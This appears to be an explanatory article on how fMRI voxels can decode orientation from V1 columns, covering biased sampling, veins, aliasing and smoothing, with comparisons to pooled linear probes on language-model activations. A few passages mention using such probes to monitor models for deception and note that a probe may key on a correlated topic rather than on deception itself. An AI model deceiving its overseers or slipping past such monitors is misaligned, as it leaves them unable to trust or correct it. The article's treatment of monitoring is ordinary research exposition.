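# What Coarse, Averaged Signals Reveal About Fine-Grained Representations in Brains and Neural Networks

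## Columns, voxels, activations and probes

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen content of the blood. A scan divides the brain into small blocks, or voxels, and gives one number for each every few seconds. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, neurons that respond to the same edge orientation cluster in columns less than a millimetre wide. An ordinary voxel covers several of these columns, so its value should depend very little on orientation. In 2005, two research groups nevertheless used voxel values to identify the orientation of a striped pattern, or grating. Neuroscientists have disputed the source of that orientation information ever since.

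People who monitor large language models face a related problem. A model computes thousands of internal numbers for each fragment of text, and these people often average them before testing for signs of error or deception. An important difference from fMRI is that they can usually read every number and choose what to average, whereas the scanner and the blood vessels determine what goes into a voxel.

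### Orientation columns in V1

V1 contains a retinotopic map of the visual field, meaning that neighbouring parts of the retina project to neighbouring parts of V1. Each neuron responds only to what appears in a small region of the field, its receptive field. Most V1 neurons also have orientation tuning, which means they respond best to an edge or bar at one particular angle and less as it turns away from that angle. *Feasibility of functional magnetic resonance imaging of ocular dominance and orientation preference* (Menezes de Oliveira, Pang and colleagues, 2019) simulates neurons with a tuning width of about 40°, measured between the two angles at which the response falls to half its peak. With this width, a neuron tuned to vertical gives half its maximum response to a bar that leans 20° to either side. A left-leaning bar, a right-leaning bar and a fainter vertical one can all produce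 the same response in that neuron, so identifying the angle takes a population of neurons with different preferences.

Neurons stacked through the depth of the cortex tend to share a preferred orientation and together form an orientation column. Across the surface, the preferred orientation rotates gradually, in many places around a central point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. A patch that contains the whole range of preferred orientations is called a hypercolumn.

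Published column sizes vary, partly because studies measure different things. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, say columns in many regions of cortex are 0.2 to 0.5 mm across. For human V1, de Lange and Ekman (2018), in *Framing orientation selectivity*, give a pattern that repeats every 0.5 to 1 mm, while Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022), in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, cite animal recordings in which a full hypercolumn spans about 2 mm. A common working figure for human column width is 0.7 to 0.8 mm. At 0.75 mm, a voxel 2 mm on a side lying flat against the cortex covers about seven columns, and a 3 mm voxel covers sixteen. If columns are 0.5 mm wide, the counts rise to sixteen and thirty-six. On any of these figures, as de Lange and Ekman put it, an unbiased sample 2 to 3 mm wide would capture neurons with every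 orientation preference.

### What a voxel measures

When neurons in a brain region become more active, blood brings in more oxygen than the tissue uses, so the concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. Deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal by disturbing the local magnetic field, so the signal rises as the concentration falls. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Himmelberg and colleagues recall that some of the method's pioneers expected active regions to look darker, but experiments with visual stimuli showed that they look brighter.

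The BOLD signal is related to neural activity in a complicated way. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of pattern methods, attributes the signal mainly to the input that neurons receive rather than to their own firing. Yet when experimenters varied the contrast of an image, the signal in human V1 rose in proportion to firing rates recorded in monkey V1. Himmelberg and colleagues describe this and several similar comparisons. For orientation, whether the signal reflects input or firing probably matters less than how much it is blurred.

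Some of that blurring is in time. Neural events take milliseconds, but the BOLD response trails them by about 2 seconds, peaks at 5 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline at around 10, according to *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (Guest and Love, 2017). A code that depended on the precise timing of spikes, without changing their total number, would leave almost no trace in the BOLD signal.

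The spatial blur comes from the blood vessels. Researchers describe it with a point-spread function, the spread of BOLD response that a single point of neural activity would produce. Himmelberg and colleagues quote an older estimate for V1 of about 3.5 mm wide at half height. Researchers made estimates of this kind by showing people small visual stimuli and measuring how far activity extended over the retinotopic map. But Chaimow, Yacoub and colleagues explain in *Spatial specificity of the functional MRI blood oxygenation response* that receptive fields have their own width and scatter, so a small stimulus drives a fairly broad patch of neurons and some of the measured spread is neural. They instead used ocular dominance columns, strips of V1 that favour input from one eye, and fitted a model to scans at 7 tesla (most research scanners use 3 tesla). Their most probable widths were 0.82 mm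 and 1.02 mm for two types of scan.

The spread of the BOLD signal also varies with depth in the cortex. In four volunteers, again at 7 tesla, Fracasso, Dumoulin and Petridou (2021), in *Point-spread function of the BOLD response across columns and cortical depth*, measured the spread in V2, the area next to V1. It was 1.78 mm near the surface of the cortex and 0.83 mm near the white matter beneath it. The difference fits the way blood drains, since small veins carry blood, and the signal with it, up towards larger veins on the surface. *Advances in High-Field BOLD fMRI* points out that large veins can produce signal changes far from the active neurons, so smaller voxels do not by themselves make a sharper picture.

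Each voxel value reflects a large number of neurons, although sources disagree about how many. Weldon and Olman give a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter, so a 2 mm voxel full of grey matter would hold about 400,000 neurons and a 3 mm voxel about 1.35 million. Guest and Love put the figure at about a million. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) gives only 40,000 for a 3 mm voxel, which is fewer than Weldon and Olman's density implies for a single cubic millimetre.

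A simple model of the measurement treats a voxel's value v as a weighted sum of the activity r of nearby neurons:

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + noise

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) models a voxel's signal as a weighted sum of neural activity, with positive weights that shrink with distance from the voxel's centre. Guest and Love illustrate how such sums lose information with 3 + 5 and 6 + 2, which both make 8, so the total alone doesn't reveal which pair produced it. How much a voxel loses depends on how quickly a property changes across the cortex. Receptive-field position changes slowly, so it is similar in neighbouring neurons and the average preserves it. Orientation preference changes quickly, so averaging weakens it, though probably not to zero, because a voxel is unlikely to sample every orientation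 equally.

### Reading a stimulus from many voxels

In a readout, or decoding analysis, researchers look for information in the pattern across voxels rather than in any single voxel. For example, an experimenter repeatedly shows a volunteer two gratings, one leaning left and one leaning right, and records the value of every V1 voxel on each trial. A linear classifier assigns each voxel a positive or negative weight so that the weighted sum tends to be high for one grating and low for the other.

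With more voxels than trials, a classifier can nearly always find weights that separate the trials it was fitted to, even if the data are pure noise. Experimenters therefore fit it on some of the data, usually whole scanning runs, and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with a different part held out each time and average the results. They compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally frequent orientations and 12.5% for eight. An accuracy of 60% is stronger evidence when there are more test trials. Someone guessing at random between two orientations would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 120 out of 200 only about three times in a thousand.

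Very weak preferences in many voxels can add up to a good readout. Suppose each voxel's average response to the two gratings differs by only a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. One voxel then identifies the grating on 52% of trials, barely above chance. If 400 such voxels have independent noise and the classifier finds the best weights, the separation grows with the square root of the number of voxels, to two standard deviations, and accuracy reaches 84%. Real voxels share some of their noise, so the actual gain may be smaller. The calculation is the same whatever causes each voxel's slight preference, so accuracy alone cannot show where the preference comes from.

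### Activations, features and pooling

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically several thousand numbers long. A text of N tokens, with D numbers per activation, yields a table of N rows and D columns at every layer.

Researchers often describe an activation in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the D-dimensional space that stands for one property, such as the text being in French, and the activation's extent along that direction indicates how strongly the property is present. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120° apart,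 an activation of length 1 along one of them also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. A single number in an activation may therefore contribute to many features. On this view, a network's fine-grained structure consists of which features are active at which tokens, and researchers try to recover it with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

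A linear probe is the counterpart of the voxel classifier. It computes a score w·x + b from an activation vector x, using learned weights w and a constant b, while the network stays fixed. A common measure of its quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A text yields many activations, and a monitor usually wants one verdict. Pooling reduces the many to one:

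- Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens. With a linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then scores the result or scores every token and averages the scores.
- Maximum pooling keeps the largest value, usually the score of the single most suspicious token.
- Last-token pooling reads only the final activation. Later tokens draw on earlier ones inside the model, so this vector already contains a compressed version of what came before.
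- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on how well each activation matches a learned vector.
- Covariance pooling averages products of learned combinations of the activations, and so registers numbers that rise and fall together. A number that is +1 at half the tokens and −1 at the other half has a mean of zero, but its square has a mean of 1.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried mean, attention and covariance pooling on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model tuned to predict world events. Their probes used activations from the model's written reasoning to estimate whether its forecast would turn out correct. These estimates matched the actual rate of success much better than the model's stated confidence did. A pooled signal can evidently be useful even when no one has identified the features behind it.

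### Imposed and chosen averaging

An fMRI experimenter can choose the voxel size and the brain region, but the particular sets of neurons that voxels sample are "not under our control", as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen put it. The experimenter also cannot go back and look at the individual neurons. In contrast, someone with access to a neural network's internals can compare a pooled score with the token-by-token record it came from, change the pooling rule and run the same text again. Outside users of a commercial model generally see only its output, and storing every activation of a busy system is expensive, but the developer could grant access or pay for the storage.

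Voxels and mean pooling also average over different things, neurons in one case and tokens in the other. Mean pooling keeps the D dimensions separate, so two features that point in different directions remain distinct in the average, although their positions in the text are lost. The order of units in a language model's layer is arbitrary, unlike the arrangement of neurons in V1, so nothing corresponds exactly to a preference that changes gradually across millimetres of tissue.

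How well a measurement preserves the distances between activity patterns also depends on the signs of its weights. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* explains that a measurement mixing neurons with random positive and negative weights would roughly preserve these distances. Voxels instead take local averages with nonnegative weights, which can distort them. An engineer compressing activations can choose random mixtures, but a neuroscientist using a scanner cannot.

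Researchers can average the units of a neural network to simulate voxels, then check the averages against a complete record of the units, which nobody can do for the neurons in a real voxel. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated voxels from AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose early layers, unlike those of a language model, are laid out as maps of the image. They computed local averages of its units to imitate a scanner's measurements and found that the averaging strongly changed which images appeared similar. They could still identify which of five layers had generated the data, provided that their analysis included a model of the averaging.

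### Three questions about a readout

Disputes about coarse signals often run together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the coarse signal carry information about the stimulus or the behaviour?
2. Does that information come from the fine-grained structure?
3. Can the fine-grained pattern itself be recovered?

Accuracy above chance on held-out data is enough to establish that information is present, but a failure to decode it is harder to interpret. de-Wit and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers could decode a scene's spatial layout, but not its meaning, from voxels in the parahippocampal place area, a scene-sensitive region. They note that the region could still represent meaning, because a very small number of neurons could do so without a detectable effect on any voxel. They also warn that a pattern an experimenter can decode may have no influence on the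 rest of the brain, in which case it is information only for the experimenter.

High decoding accuracy does not show where the information comes from. Voxels might differ slightly in their mix of columns, orientation preference might also vary over a much larger scale, or the edge of the grating might produce a difference of its own, and more than one of these can be true. At a symposium organised by Freeman, Merriam and Konkle (2013), *Decoding and the spatial scale of cortical organization*, Seong-Gi Kim presented an analysis of detailed scans of cat visual cortex, reduced to a resolution as coarse as 3 mm. A classifier still predicted the orientation above chance. It also did so when the analysts kept only the variation near the scale of local irregularities in the columns, and when they kept only much broader variation, with slightly better accuracy for the finer scale. De Lange and Ekman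 observe that the conclusions of the 2005 experiments do not directly depend on the source of the information. The source does matter to anyone who wants to infer columns from a readout, or who relies on a probe to respond to deception itself rather than to a topic that happened to accompany deception in the training examples.

Recovering the fine pattern requires far more. Even a classifier that did draw on columns would return only a label such as "left-leaning", and many different column maps would produce the same voxel values. Likewise, countless sets of 500 activations have the same mean. For the brain, the direct approach is to scan at the scale of the columns. Weldon and Olman list orientation columns among the structures already visualised in human V1, but a more recent attempt gives reason for caution. Olman (2025), in *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI at 0.6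 mm*, obtained good data from 13 people, with about three quarters of the voxels in the chosen regions responding clearly to the gratings. The orientation preferences of individual voxels did not reliably match between the first and second halves of a session. The scans did reliably show a radial bias, a stronger response to orientations that point towards the centre of gaze. They therefore contained reliable information about orientation but gave no reliable map of the columns, even though the voxels were smaller than the usual estimate of a column's width.

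## The view that fine-grained selectivity leaks into coarse signals

The biased-sampling proposal explains how orientation columns could give voxels the slight preferences that a classifier combines. No voxel covers equal amounts of cortex tuned to every orientation, so a voxel with slightly more columns that prefer left-leaning gratings responds a little more strongly to those gratings. Voxel patterns would then be sensitive to structure much finer than the voxels themselves, an effect researchers call fMRI hyperacuity. The best early evidence for the proposal came from the two 2005 experiments published in *Nature Neuroscience*.

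### Eight orientations from 3 mm voxels

Kamitani and Tong, in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, scanned four people at 3 tesla, with voxels 3 mm on a side. Each person saw gratings at eight orientations, 22.5° apart, in 16-second blocks, with 20 to 24 blocks per orientation. The grating filled a ring around the centre of gaze and flashed on and off. Its stripes moved to a new random position with each flash, so no point on the screen was consistently lighter for one orientation than for another. For each block, a linear classifier computed eight weighted sums of the voxel values, one per orientation, and chose the orientation with the highest sum.

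Single voxels had only weak orientation preferences, but with 400 voxels from V1 and V2, the classifier's root-mean-square error was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° in the four people. Random guessing would give 52.8°. This measure weights large mistakes heavily. For example, a classifier that was wrong by 90° on 4% of blocks and perfect on the rest would score 18°. Most mistakes fell on a neighbouring orientation. The classifier treated the eight orientations as unrelated categories, so these mistakes indicate that similar orientations produced similar patterns across the voxels.

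Two results support the idea that these preferences are real and local. First, when two of the four people returned for a second session, a classifier fitted to their first session did hardly worse than it had within a session. Its error was 18.9° after 31 days for one person and 21.7° after 40 days for the other. Second, when the left and right halves of the screen showed independent gratings, a classifier using voxels from one hemisphere identified the grating in the opposite half of the visual field, which projects to that hemisphere, on 96.1% of trials. It identified the grating on the same side on only 54.9%, where chance was 50%. Eye movements can't explain this difference, because they would have affected both hemispheres.

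The most direct test of where the information came from was a control for radial bias. Kamitani and Tong divided the voxels into 16 groups according to their direction from the centre of gaze, like slices of a cake, and adjusted the data so that every group had the same average response on every trial. This removes any preference that a whole slice shares. With 200 voxels, the mean error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°. They concluded that local variation supplied most of the information and that radial bias might account for a small part. However, the adjustment does not remove gradual changes within a slice, including any that run outwards from the centre of gaze. The inner and outer edges of the ring could in principle cause such changes, although they tried to avoid voxels that responded to the edges.

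They also simulated the sampling process with 100 voxels that sampled a row of 100,000 model columns. The voxels shifted slightly from trial to trial to imitate small head movements. The preferred orientation advanced by the same amount from each column to the next in one version, and by a randomly varying amount in the other. The classifier did poorly with the regular columns, but with the irregular ones it performed much as it had with the human data. Irregular columns could therefore be enough to produce the human result, provided that human columns are similarly irregular and the blood vessels do not blur the differences away.

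A further experiment makes it less likely that the classifier relied on a purely physical property of the image. People viewed two overlapping gratings at right angles and attended to one of them. A classifier fitted to brain responses to single gratings, using 800 voxels from several visual areas, identified the attended one on nearly 80% of trials. The image was the same whichever grating people attended to, so the difference in responses must have arisen in the brain. Attention could still have acted through a coarse map of orientation, in which case columns would not be needed to explain the result.

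### Gratings that people could not see

Haynes and Rees, in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, also used 3 mm voxels at 3 tesla, but showed gratings at only two orientations, 45° to the left and right of vertical. In each of four people, they took the 100 V1 voxels that responded most strongly to the gratings. Between 22% and 60% of these voxels had a statistically significant preference for one orientation, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The preferences were also repeatable, with correlations of between 0.47 and 0.83 between the first and second halves of the session.

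The single most selective voxel identified the grating in about 60% of individual brain images. Accuracy rose to about 80% with 20 to 50 voxels and then levelled off. When Haynes and Rees averaged all the V1 voxels, the two gratings produced no detectable difference. This would be expected if some voxels prefer the left-leaning grating and others the right-leaning one, because their preferences cancel in the average. The preferences in a coarse map that contained both would cancel in the same way.

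In a second experiment, each grating appeared for 17 milliseconds at a time, between much longer presentations of a bright pattern that made its orientation invisible. Participants guessed the orientation correctly 50.3% of the time. A classifier using 100 V1 voxels reached about 57%, significantly above chance in each of the four participants. A single voxel was not enough. The margin is small, and the 900 images per person came from only 90 trials, so they were not independent tests. Still, the result is hard to attribute to deliberate strategies such as following the stripes with the eyes, because participants did not know which way the stripes ran.

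Haynes and Rees gave anatomical reasons to expect voxels to be biased towards particular orientations. Published maps of monkey cortex contain stretches of 1 to 2 mm in which the preferred orientation hardly changes, as well as abrupt breaks in the pattern. Their simulations with such a map produced moderate preferences in voxels like theirs. Cortical folding adds to the bias, because voxels cut through the folded sheet at different angles and so contain different numbers of columns for each orientation. Haynes and Rees found no difference in bias between the parts of the ring where the stripes pointed towards the centre of gaze and those where the stripes ran across that direction.

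### Why a larger voxel need not lose information

Kamitani and Sawahata (2010), in *Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information*, argued that a voxel's preference need not vanish as the voxel grows and takes in more cells of every kind. The paper was part of a dispute over whether smoothing the data removes fine-grained information. Their model has two kinds of cell, one preferring stimulus 1 and the other stimulus 2. A cell's response is +0.5 to its preferred stimulus and −0.5 to the other, plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ. A voxel contains M cells, and each cell independently has an equal chance of preferring either stimulus.

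Let M₁ be the number of cells that prefer stimulus 1 and M₂ the number that prefer stimulus 2. The voxel's average response to stimulus 1 is (M₁ − M₂)/2, and its response to stimulus 2 is the negative of that, so the two differ by M₁ − M₂. As with coin tosses, this imbalance averages zero over many voxels but has a standard deviation of √M, where M is the number of cells in the voxel. A voxel with 100 cells typically has about 10 more of one kind than the other, or 10% of its cells, while a voxel with 10,000 cells has about 100 more, or 1%.

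The noise also grows as the square root of M, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. Its standard deviation is σ√M, or 10σ in the small voxel and 100σ in the large one. What matters to a classifier is the separation d′, the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

d′ = |M₁ − M₂| / (σ√M)

The typical value is about 1/σ, whatever the size of the voxel, so on these assumptions one large voxel is as informative, on average, as one small one. But a given area of cortex has room for fewer large voxels. Nine 1 mm voxels cover the same area of cortical surface as one 3 mm voxel, and their combined separation would be three times as great, so smaller voxels would still be better for a fixed area.

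The model treats each cell's preference as independent, but neurons in the same V1 column share a preference, so it makes more sense to count columns. If a voxel held 16 columns and each preferred one of two gratings at random, the typical imbalance would be four columns, or a quarter of the voxel. But preferred orientation rotates in a fairly orderly way across V1, which balances a voxel better than random preferences would. The remaining imbalance depends on how irregular the rotation is.

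The noise assumption matters even more. If the noise in any two cells has a correlation of ρ, the typical separation becomes:

d′ ≈ 1 / (σ√(1 + (M − 1)ρ))

Suppose ρ is only 0.01. A voxel of 100 cells then loses 29% of the separation it would have had with independent noise, and a voxel of 10,000 cells loses 90%. The large voxel has about a seventh of the small one's separation. Shared fluctuations do not cancel within a voxel, so they grow in proportion to M, while the imbalance grows only as the square root of M. Scanner noise has the opposite effect. As Kamitani and Tong note, smaller voxels have a worse signal-to-noise ratio, which is one reason researchers used 3 mm voxels.

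### Combining voxels with shared noise

The figures from Haynes and Rees allow a rough check on how voxels combine. For two equally frequent stimuli and normally distributed noise, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If 25 voxels were each this accurate and had independent noise, their combined d′ would be 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, which gives an accuracy of about 89%. Fifty such voxels would give about 96%. The observed plateau of 80% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, which would require only about 11 such voxels.

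Part of the shortfall arises because Haynes and Rees added voxels in order of how strong their preference was in the training data. The 60% accuracy is that of the best voxel, and each later one tended to contribute less. If the other 24 voxels each had half the separation of the best, the combined d′ would be 1.34 and the accuracy about 75%, even with independent noise. The observed 80% is therefore quite a good result for a set of unequal voxels.

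Voxels also share noise, and its effect on decoding depends on which orientations the voxels prefer. Take two voxels that each have a d′ of 0.5. With independent noise, their combined d′ is 0.71. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5 and they prefer the same grating, the combined d′ drops to 0.58, because adding the voxels together cancels less of the noise. If they prefer opposite gratings, it rises to 1, because the classifier can subtract one voxel from the other, which removes much of the noise and combines their orientation signals. A fluctuation that raises the signal across all of V1, such as one caused by breathing, may therefore do little harm. Noise that resembles the response to a change in orientation harms decoding the most, because no choice of weights can separate it from the signal.

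Neighbouring voxels are likely to share both noise and preference. Blood vessels and the software that corrects for head movement both blur activity across voxel boundaries. Kamitani and Sawahata point out that the head-movement correction often replaces a voxel's value with a mixture of its own value and its neighbours', so each corrected voxel represents a wider region than its nominal size.

The classifier must also learn its weights from limited data. Haynes and Rees used a method that estimates how the noise in every pair of voxels varies together, which requires 1,275 numbers for 50 voxels. They had 476 training images, but these came from just 28 blocks of stimulation, and successive images within a block were little more than a second apart. Adding voxels increases the errors in the estimated weights, and at some point these errors cancel the benefit of the extra information.

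### Aliasing

Besides biased sampling, columns might influence large voxels through aliasing, the effect that makes the spokes of a wheel appear to turn slowly on film. The vision scientist Geoffrey Boynton suggested this in 2005. If the columns repeat every 0.95 mm and a voxel is 3 mm wide, the voxel covers 3.16 cycles. Three full cycles cancel, and the remaining 0.16 of a cycle gives the voxel a slight preference, about 5% as strong as that of the columns. The next voxel starts 0.16 of a cycle further on and has a slightly different preference. Across many voxels, the preferences would form a slow wave that repeats every 19 mm, although nothing in the cortex changes on that scale.

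Aliasing would work even with perfectly regular columns. In a simulation, Kamitani and Tong could read the orientation from such columns if the voxels stayed in exactly the same place on every trial. They doubted that aliasing contributed much to their actual brain recordings, because the brain moves a little with each heartbeat and breath, and researchers cannot fully correct for that movement.

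A stronger objection is that MRI scanners do not record patterns fine enough to cause aliasing. *Mechanisms of functional MRI based decoding of oriented grating stimuli* (Yao, 2015), a thesis that compares six proposed explanations, credits this objection to Chaimow and colleagues in 2011. A digital camera averages the light that falls on each pixel, but an MRI scanner measures the image's spatial frequencies, that is, how strongly it varies at each scale from coarse to fine, and a computer reconstructs the picture from them. With 3 mm voxels, the finest variation the scanner records has a cycle of 6 mm. A pattern that repeats every millimetre is far too fine to be recorded, so it cannot appear as a slow wave in the image. Yao therefore considers aliasing ruled out.

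### Veins that favour some columns

Blood vessels could also sample columns unevenly, as Kamitani and Tong allowed from the start. Even if every voxel contained an even mix of columns, a vein might collect more blood from some columns than from others, which would give the voxel around it a preference. Kamitani and Sawahata add that the square-root argument also applies to veins, so a large vein that drains a wide area could be as informative as a small one, under the same assumption of independent noise. Vessels might also follow the functional layout of the cortex, so that columns with similar preferences drain into the same vein. The signal in the vein would then be stronger than chance imbalance could make it.

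Thompson, Correia and Cusack (2011), in *Vascular contributions to pattern analysis*, tested the role of veins by comparing two types of scan at 3 tesla. Gradient-echo scans, the standard kind, pick up a strong signal from around larger veins, and spin-echo scans suppress much of that signal. The analysis used data from eleven people, with voxels of 3 mm and 2 mm. A classifier could distinguish horizontal from vertical gratings in V1 with the gradient-echo scans but performed at chance with the spin-echo scans. The same was true for high and low tones in auditory cortex and for responses with different fingers in motor cortex.

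Spin-echo scans are more spatially precise, so they might have been expected to do better if neurons near each voxel had supplied the information directly. But they also have a lower signal-to-noise ratio, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, and accuracy was modest to begin with. For tones at the 3 mm resolution, accuracy averaged 57.6% across the two types of scan. Spin echo was at about 50%, so gradient echo must have been at roughly 65%. A general loss of sensitivity could have lowered accuracy from that level to near chance without any special contribution from veins.

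More recent scans at 7 tesla also suggest that veins contribute to the signal. In *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026) scanned five people with 0.8 mm voxels to identify which eye was receiving a stimulus. They used gradient-echo BOLD, spin-echo BOLD and blood-volume scans, and could identify the eye with each type at every depth in the cortex. Signals from the two eyes are most separate in a layer slightly below the middle, so a readout based on local neurons should be most accurate there. Instead, accuracy increased from the deepest part up to about the middle of the cortex, then levelled off towards the surface, where the larger veins lie. Haenelt and colleagues conclude that the columnar arrangement is unlikely to be the main source of this accuracy.

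Their conclusion depends partly on how they chose the data points. When they selected points using only the deepest part of the cortex, the blood-volume scans did show a peak close to the expected layer. They treat this result as exploratory because they had few participants. A signal in a vein could also still originate in the columns. If a vein drains an uneven mixture of columns, fine-grained selectivity still reaches the voxel, but by a longer route and perhaps at some distance from the neurons.

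Experiments in cats suggest that veins are not essential for decoding orientation. Yao analysed scans of area 17, the cat's primary visual cortex, made with a contrast agent that removes the contribution of large vessels. Yao could still decode orientation at a voxel size chosen to match the human studies. In neighbouring area 18, Yao used a camera to record changes in blood from the exposed cortex and separated the vessels from the tissue. The large vessels alone gave above-chance accuracy, but less than the tissue did, and adding them to the tissue did not improve accuracy. Veins contribute much more to human scans at 3 tesla than to these measurements, so they may matter more there.

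### The voxel as a spatiotemporal filter

In 2010 Kriegeskorte, Cusack and Bandettini proposed that a voxel samples neural activity in a more complicated way than simple averaging. Blood takes time to travel from active tissue through the capillaries and into the veins, so at any moment a voxel contains blood that has just left its own tissue and blood that left other places earlier. The local arrangement of vessels determines where that earlier blood came from, and this arrangement differs from one voxel to the next.

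*Voxel + venules = multipronged sensor of fine-grained pattern information?*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, illustrates the idea with a simulation based on an anatomical drawing of the small veins in a slice of human cortex. Blood moves at 0.5 mm per second in the capillaries and ten times faster in the veins, and the simulated scanner records a voxel 1 mm wide every 100 milliseconds. The first recording reflects activity inside the voxel. By the ninth, the signal reflects activity in several separate patches of tissue around the voxel. The size of these patches depends on the speed of the blood and the duration of each recording. In 100 milliseconds, blood in the capillaries moves only 0.05 mm, so the patches can be much narrower than the voxel, or even a column.

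A voxel of this kind could respond to detail that ordinary averaging would remove. The simulation is simple, with two dimensions and straight paths through the capillaries, and it does not establish how strong the effect would be in a real scan. The general picture has some experimental support. *Improved decoding of neural activity from fMRI signals using non-separable spatiotemporal deconvolutions* compared two ways of predicting neural activity, recorded by electrodes inside the brain, from the surrounding fMRI voxels. Predictions were consistently better when the model allowed the timing of the blood response to vary with position. The combined pattern in space and time therefore contains information about neural activity, but the study did not test whether this extends to columns.

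Yao found that timing did not help classify orientation. In cat area 18, a classifier that used the changing pattern of the blood response was less accurate than one that used the pattern averaged over time. The human experiments of 2005 did not rely on timing either. Kamitani and Tong averaged the signal over each 16-second block, long enough that blood from all the patches that feed a voxel would have mixed. The voxel could still respond more strongly to one orientation if those patches contained an uneven selection of columns, but that would be biased sampling through the blood vessels.

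### How much irregular columns could contribute

Chaimow and colleagues (2011) also modelled whether irregular columns could produce a strong enough signal. They simulated ocular dominance columns, which are wider than orientation columns, then added the blur of the blood response, voxel sampling and noise, and applied a classifier. With settings typical of a 3-tesla scanner, the columns' main repeating pattern contributed nothing to the voxels, but their irregularities produced a weak signal. These irregularities leave some regions several millimetres wide with slightly more of one kind of column than the other, and the scanner can record differences that broad.

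However, the surviving signal was too weak to account for the experimental results. Even under favourable conditions, a blur of 3.5 mm led to lower accuracy than researchers had achieved at 3 tesla. Chaimow and colleagues concluded that irregularities probably play a part, alongside larger-scale preferences and veins. The 3.5 mm figure is the older estimate, which includes some neural spread. Yao argues from recordings in cats that the spread due to blood alone should be smaller than the published human values. With less blur, more of the irregularity would reach the voxels and the shortfall would be smaller.

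Yao tested the contribution of irregularities in the orientation pattern by filtering cat data to keep only variation at particular scales. In area 17, the pattern repeats about once per millimetre. Irregularities add variation at finer and coarser scales, the coarsest being roughly 0.36 cycles per millimetre. Yao treated a 1.5 mm voxel as equivalent to a 3 mm human voxel, and a voxel of that size can record nothing finer than 0.33 cycles per millimetre. Even the coarsest irregularities were therefore slightly too fine to record, and the orientation information came from coarser variation. In area 18, the equivalent voxel could record the coarsest irregularities, and Yao found no clear contribution from coarser variation.

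The result for area 17 differs from the analysis that Seong-Gi Kim, who helped plan Yao's study, presented at the 2013 symposium. In that analysis, both scales supported a readout in cat visual cortex. The choice of voxel size and of the boundary between the two scales may explain the difference. Both choices are also uncertain when researchers apply the results to people. Yao's equivalent voxel is 1.5 times as wide as one cycle of the orientation map, which matches a 3 mm human voxel only if the human map repeats every 2 mm. If it repeats every 1 mm or less, as de Lange and Ekman's figures indicate, a 3 mm voxel spans at least three cycles, and the human map would have to be considerably more irregular than the cat's for its columns to bias the voxel as much.

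## The view that coarse signals carry only coarse organisation

Biased sampling requires voxels to register differences finer than the voxels themselves, and other researchers doubt that they do. They think V1 also has a broad pattern of orientation preference that changes gradually over many millimetres, and that a classifier can decode orientation from that pattern alone.

Op de Beeck (2010) named fMRI hyperacuity and argued against it in *Against hyperacuity in brain reading*. The argument relied on smoothing, a routine step that replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours', usually with weights that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. If a classifier relied on small differences between adjacent voxels, smoothing should blur those differences and lower its accuracy, but accuracy held up. More smoothing also increased the correlation between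 the voxel patterns that the same stimulus produced on different occasions. In simulations, a large-scale map produced this increase, but a fine-scale arrangement of cells did not.

### What smoothing removes

Kamitani and Sawahata replied that smoothing makes fine detail hard to see but does not remove it. Suppose a region has N voxels, and x is the list of their values. Smoothing multiplies x by a square matrix K, in which each row holds the weights for one smoothed voxel:

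x′ = Kx

With Gaussian weights, no row of K is a combination of the other rows, so K has an inverse and x = K⁻¹x′ recovers the original values. Kamitani and Sawahata demonstrated this by blurring a small photograph and restoring it completely. The same holds for a linear classifier. If the best classifier for the original data computes wᵀx, a classifier for the smoothed data can use the weights wᵀK⁻¹, and its score is identical:

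wᵀK⁻¹x′ = wᵀx

Suppose a left-leaning grating changes the values of two voxels by +1 and −1, and smoothing then gives each voxel three quarters of its own value and one quarter of the other's. The changes shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between the voxels. Smoothing also halves any noise already in that difference, so a classifier that doubles its weight on the difference is exactly as accurate as before. If each voxel instead received half of each value, the two would become equal and the difference would be lost, so K would have no inverse.

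Kamitani and Sawahata describe other limits to the argument. It fails if the analyst merges voxels into fewer, larger ones, or uses a filter that completely removes fine variation. It can also fail if the analyst smooths the whole brain before selecting a region, because values from outside the region then leak in. Noise added after the blurring is also a problem, because undoing the blur amplifies it. The argument therefore doesn't show that fine detail survives blurring by blood vessels, which happens before the scanner adds noise.

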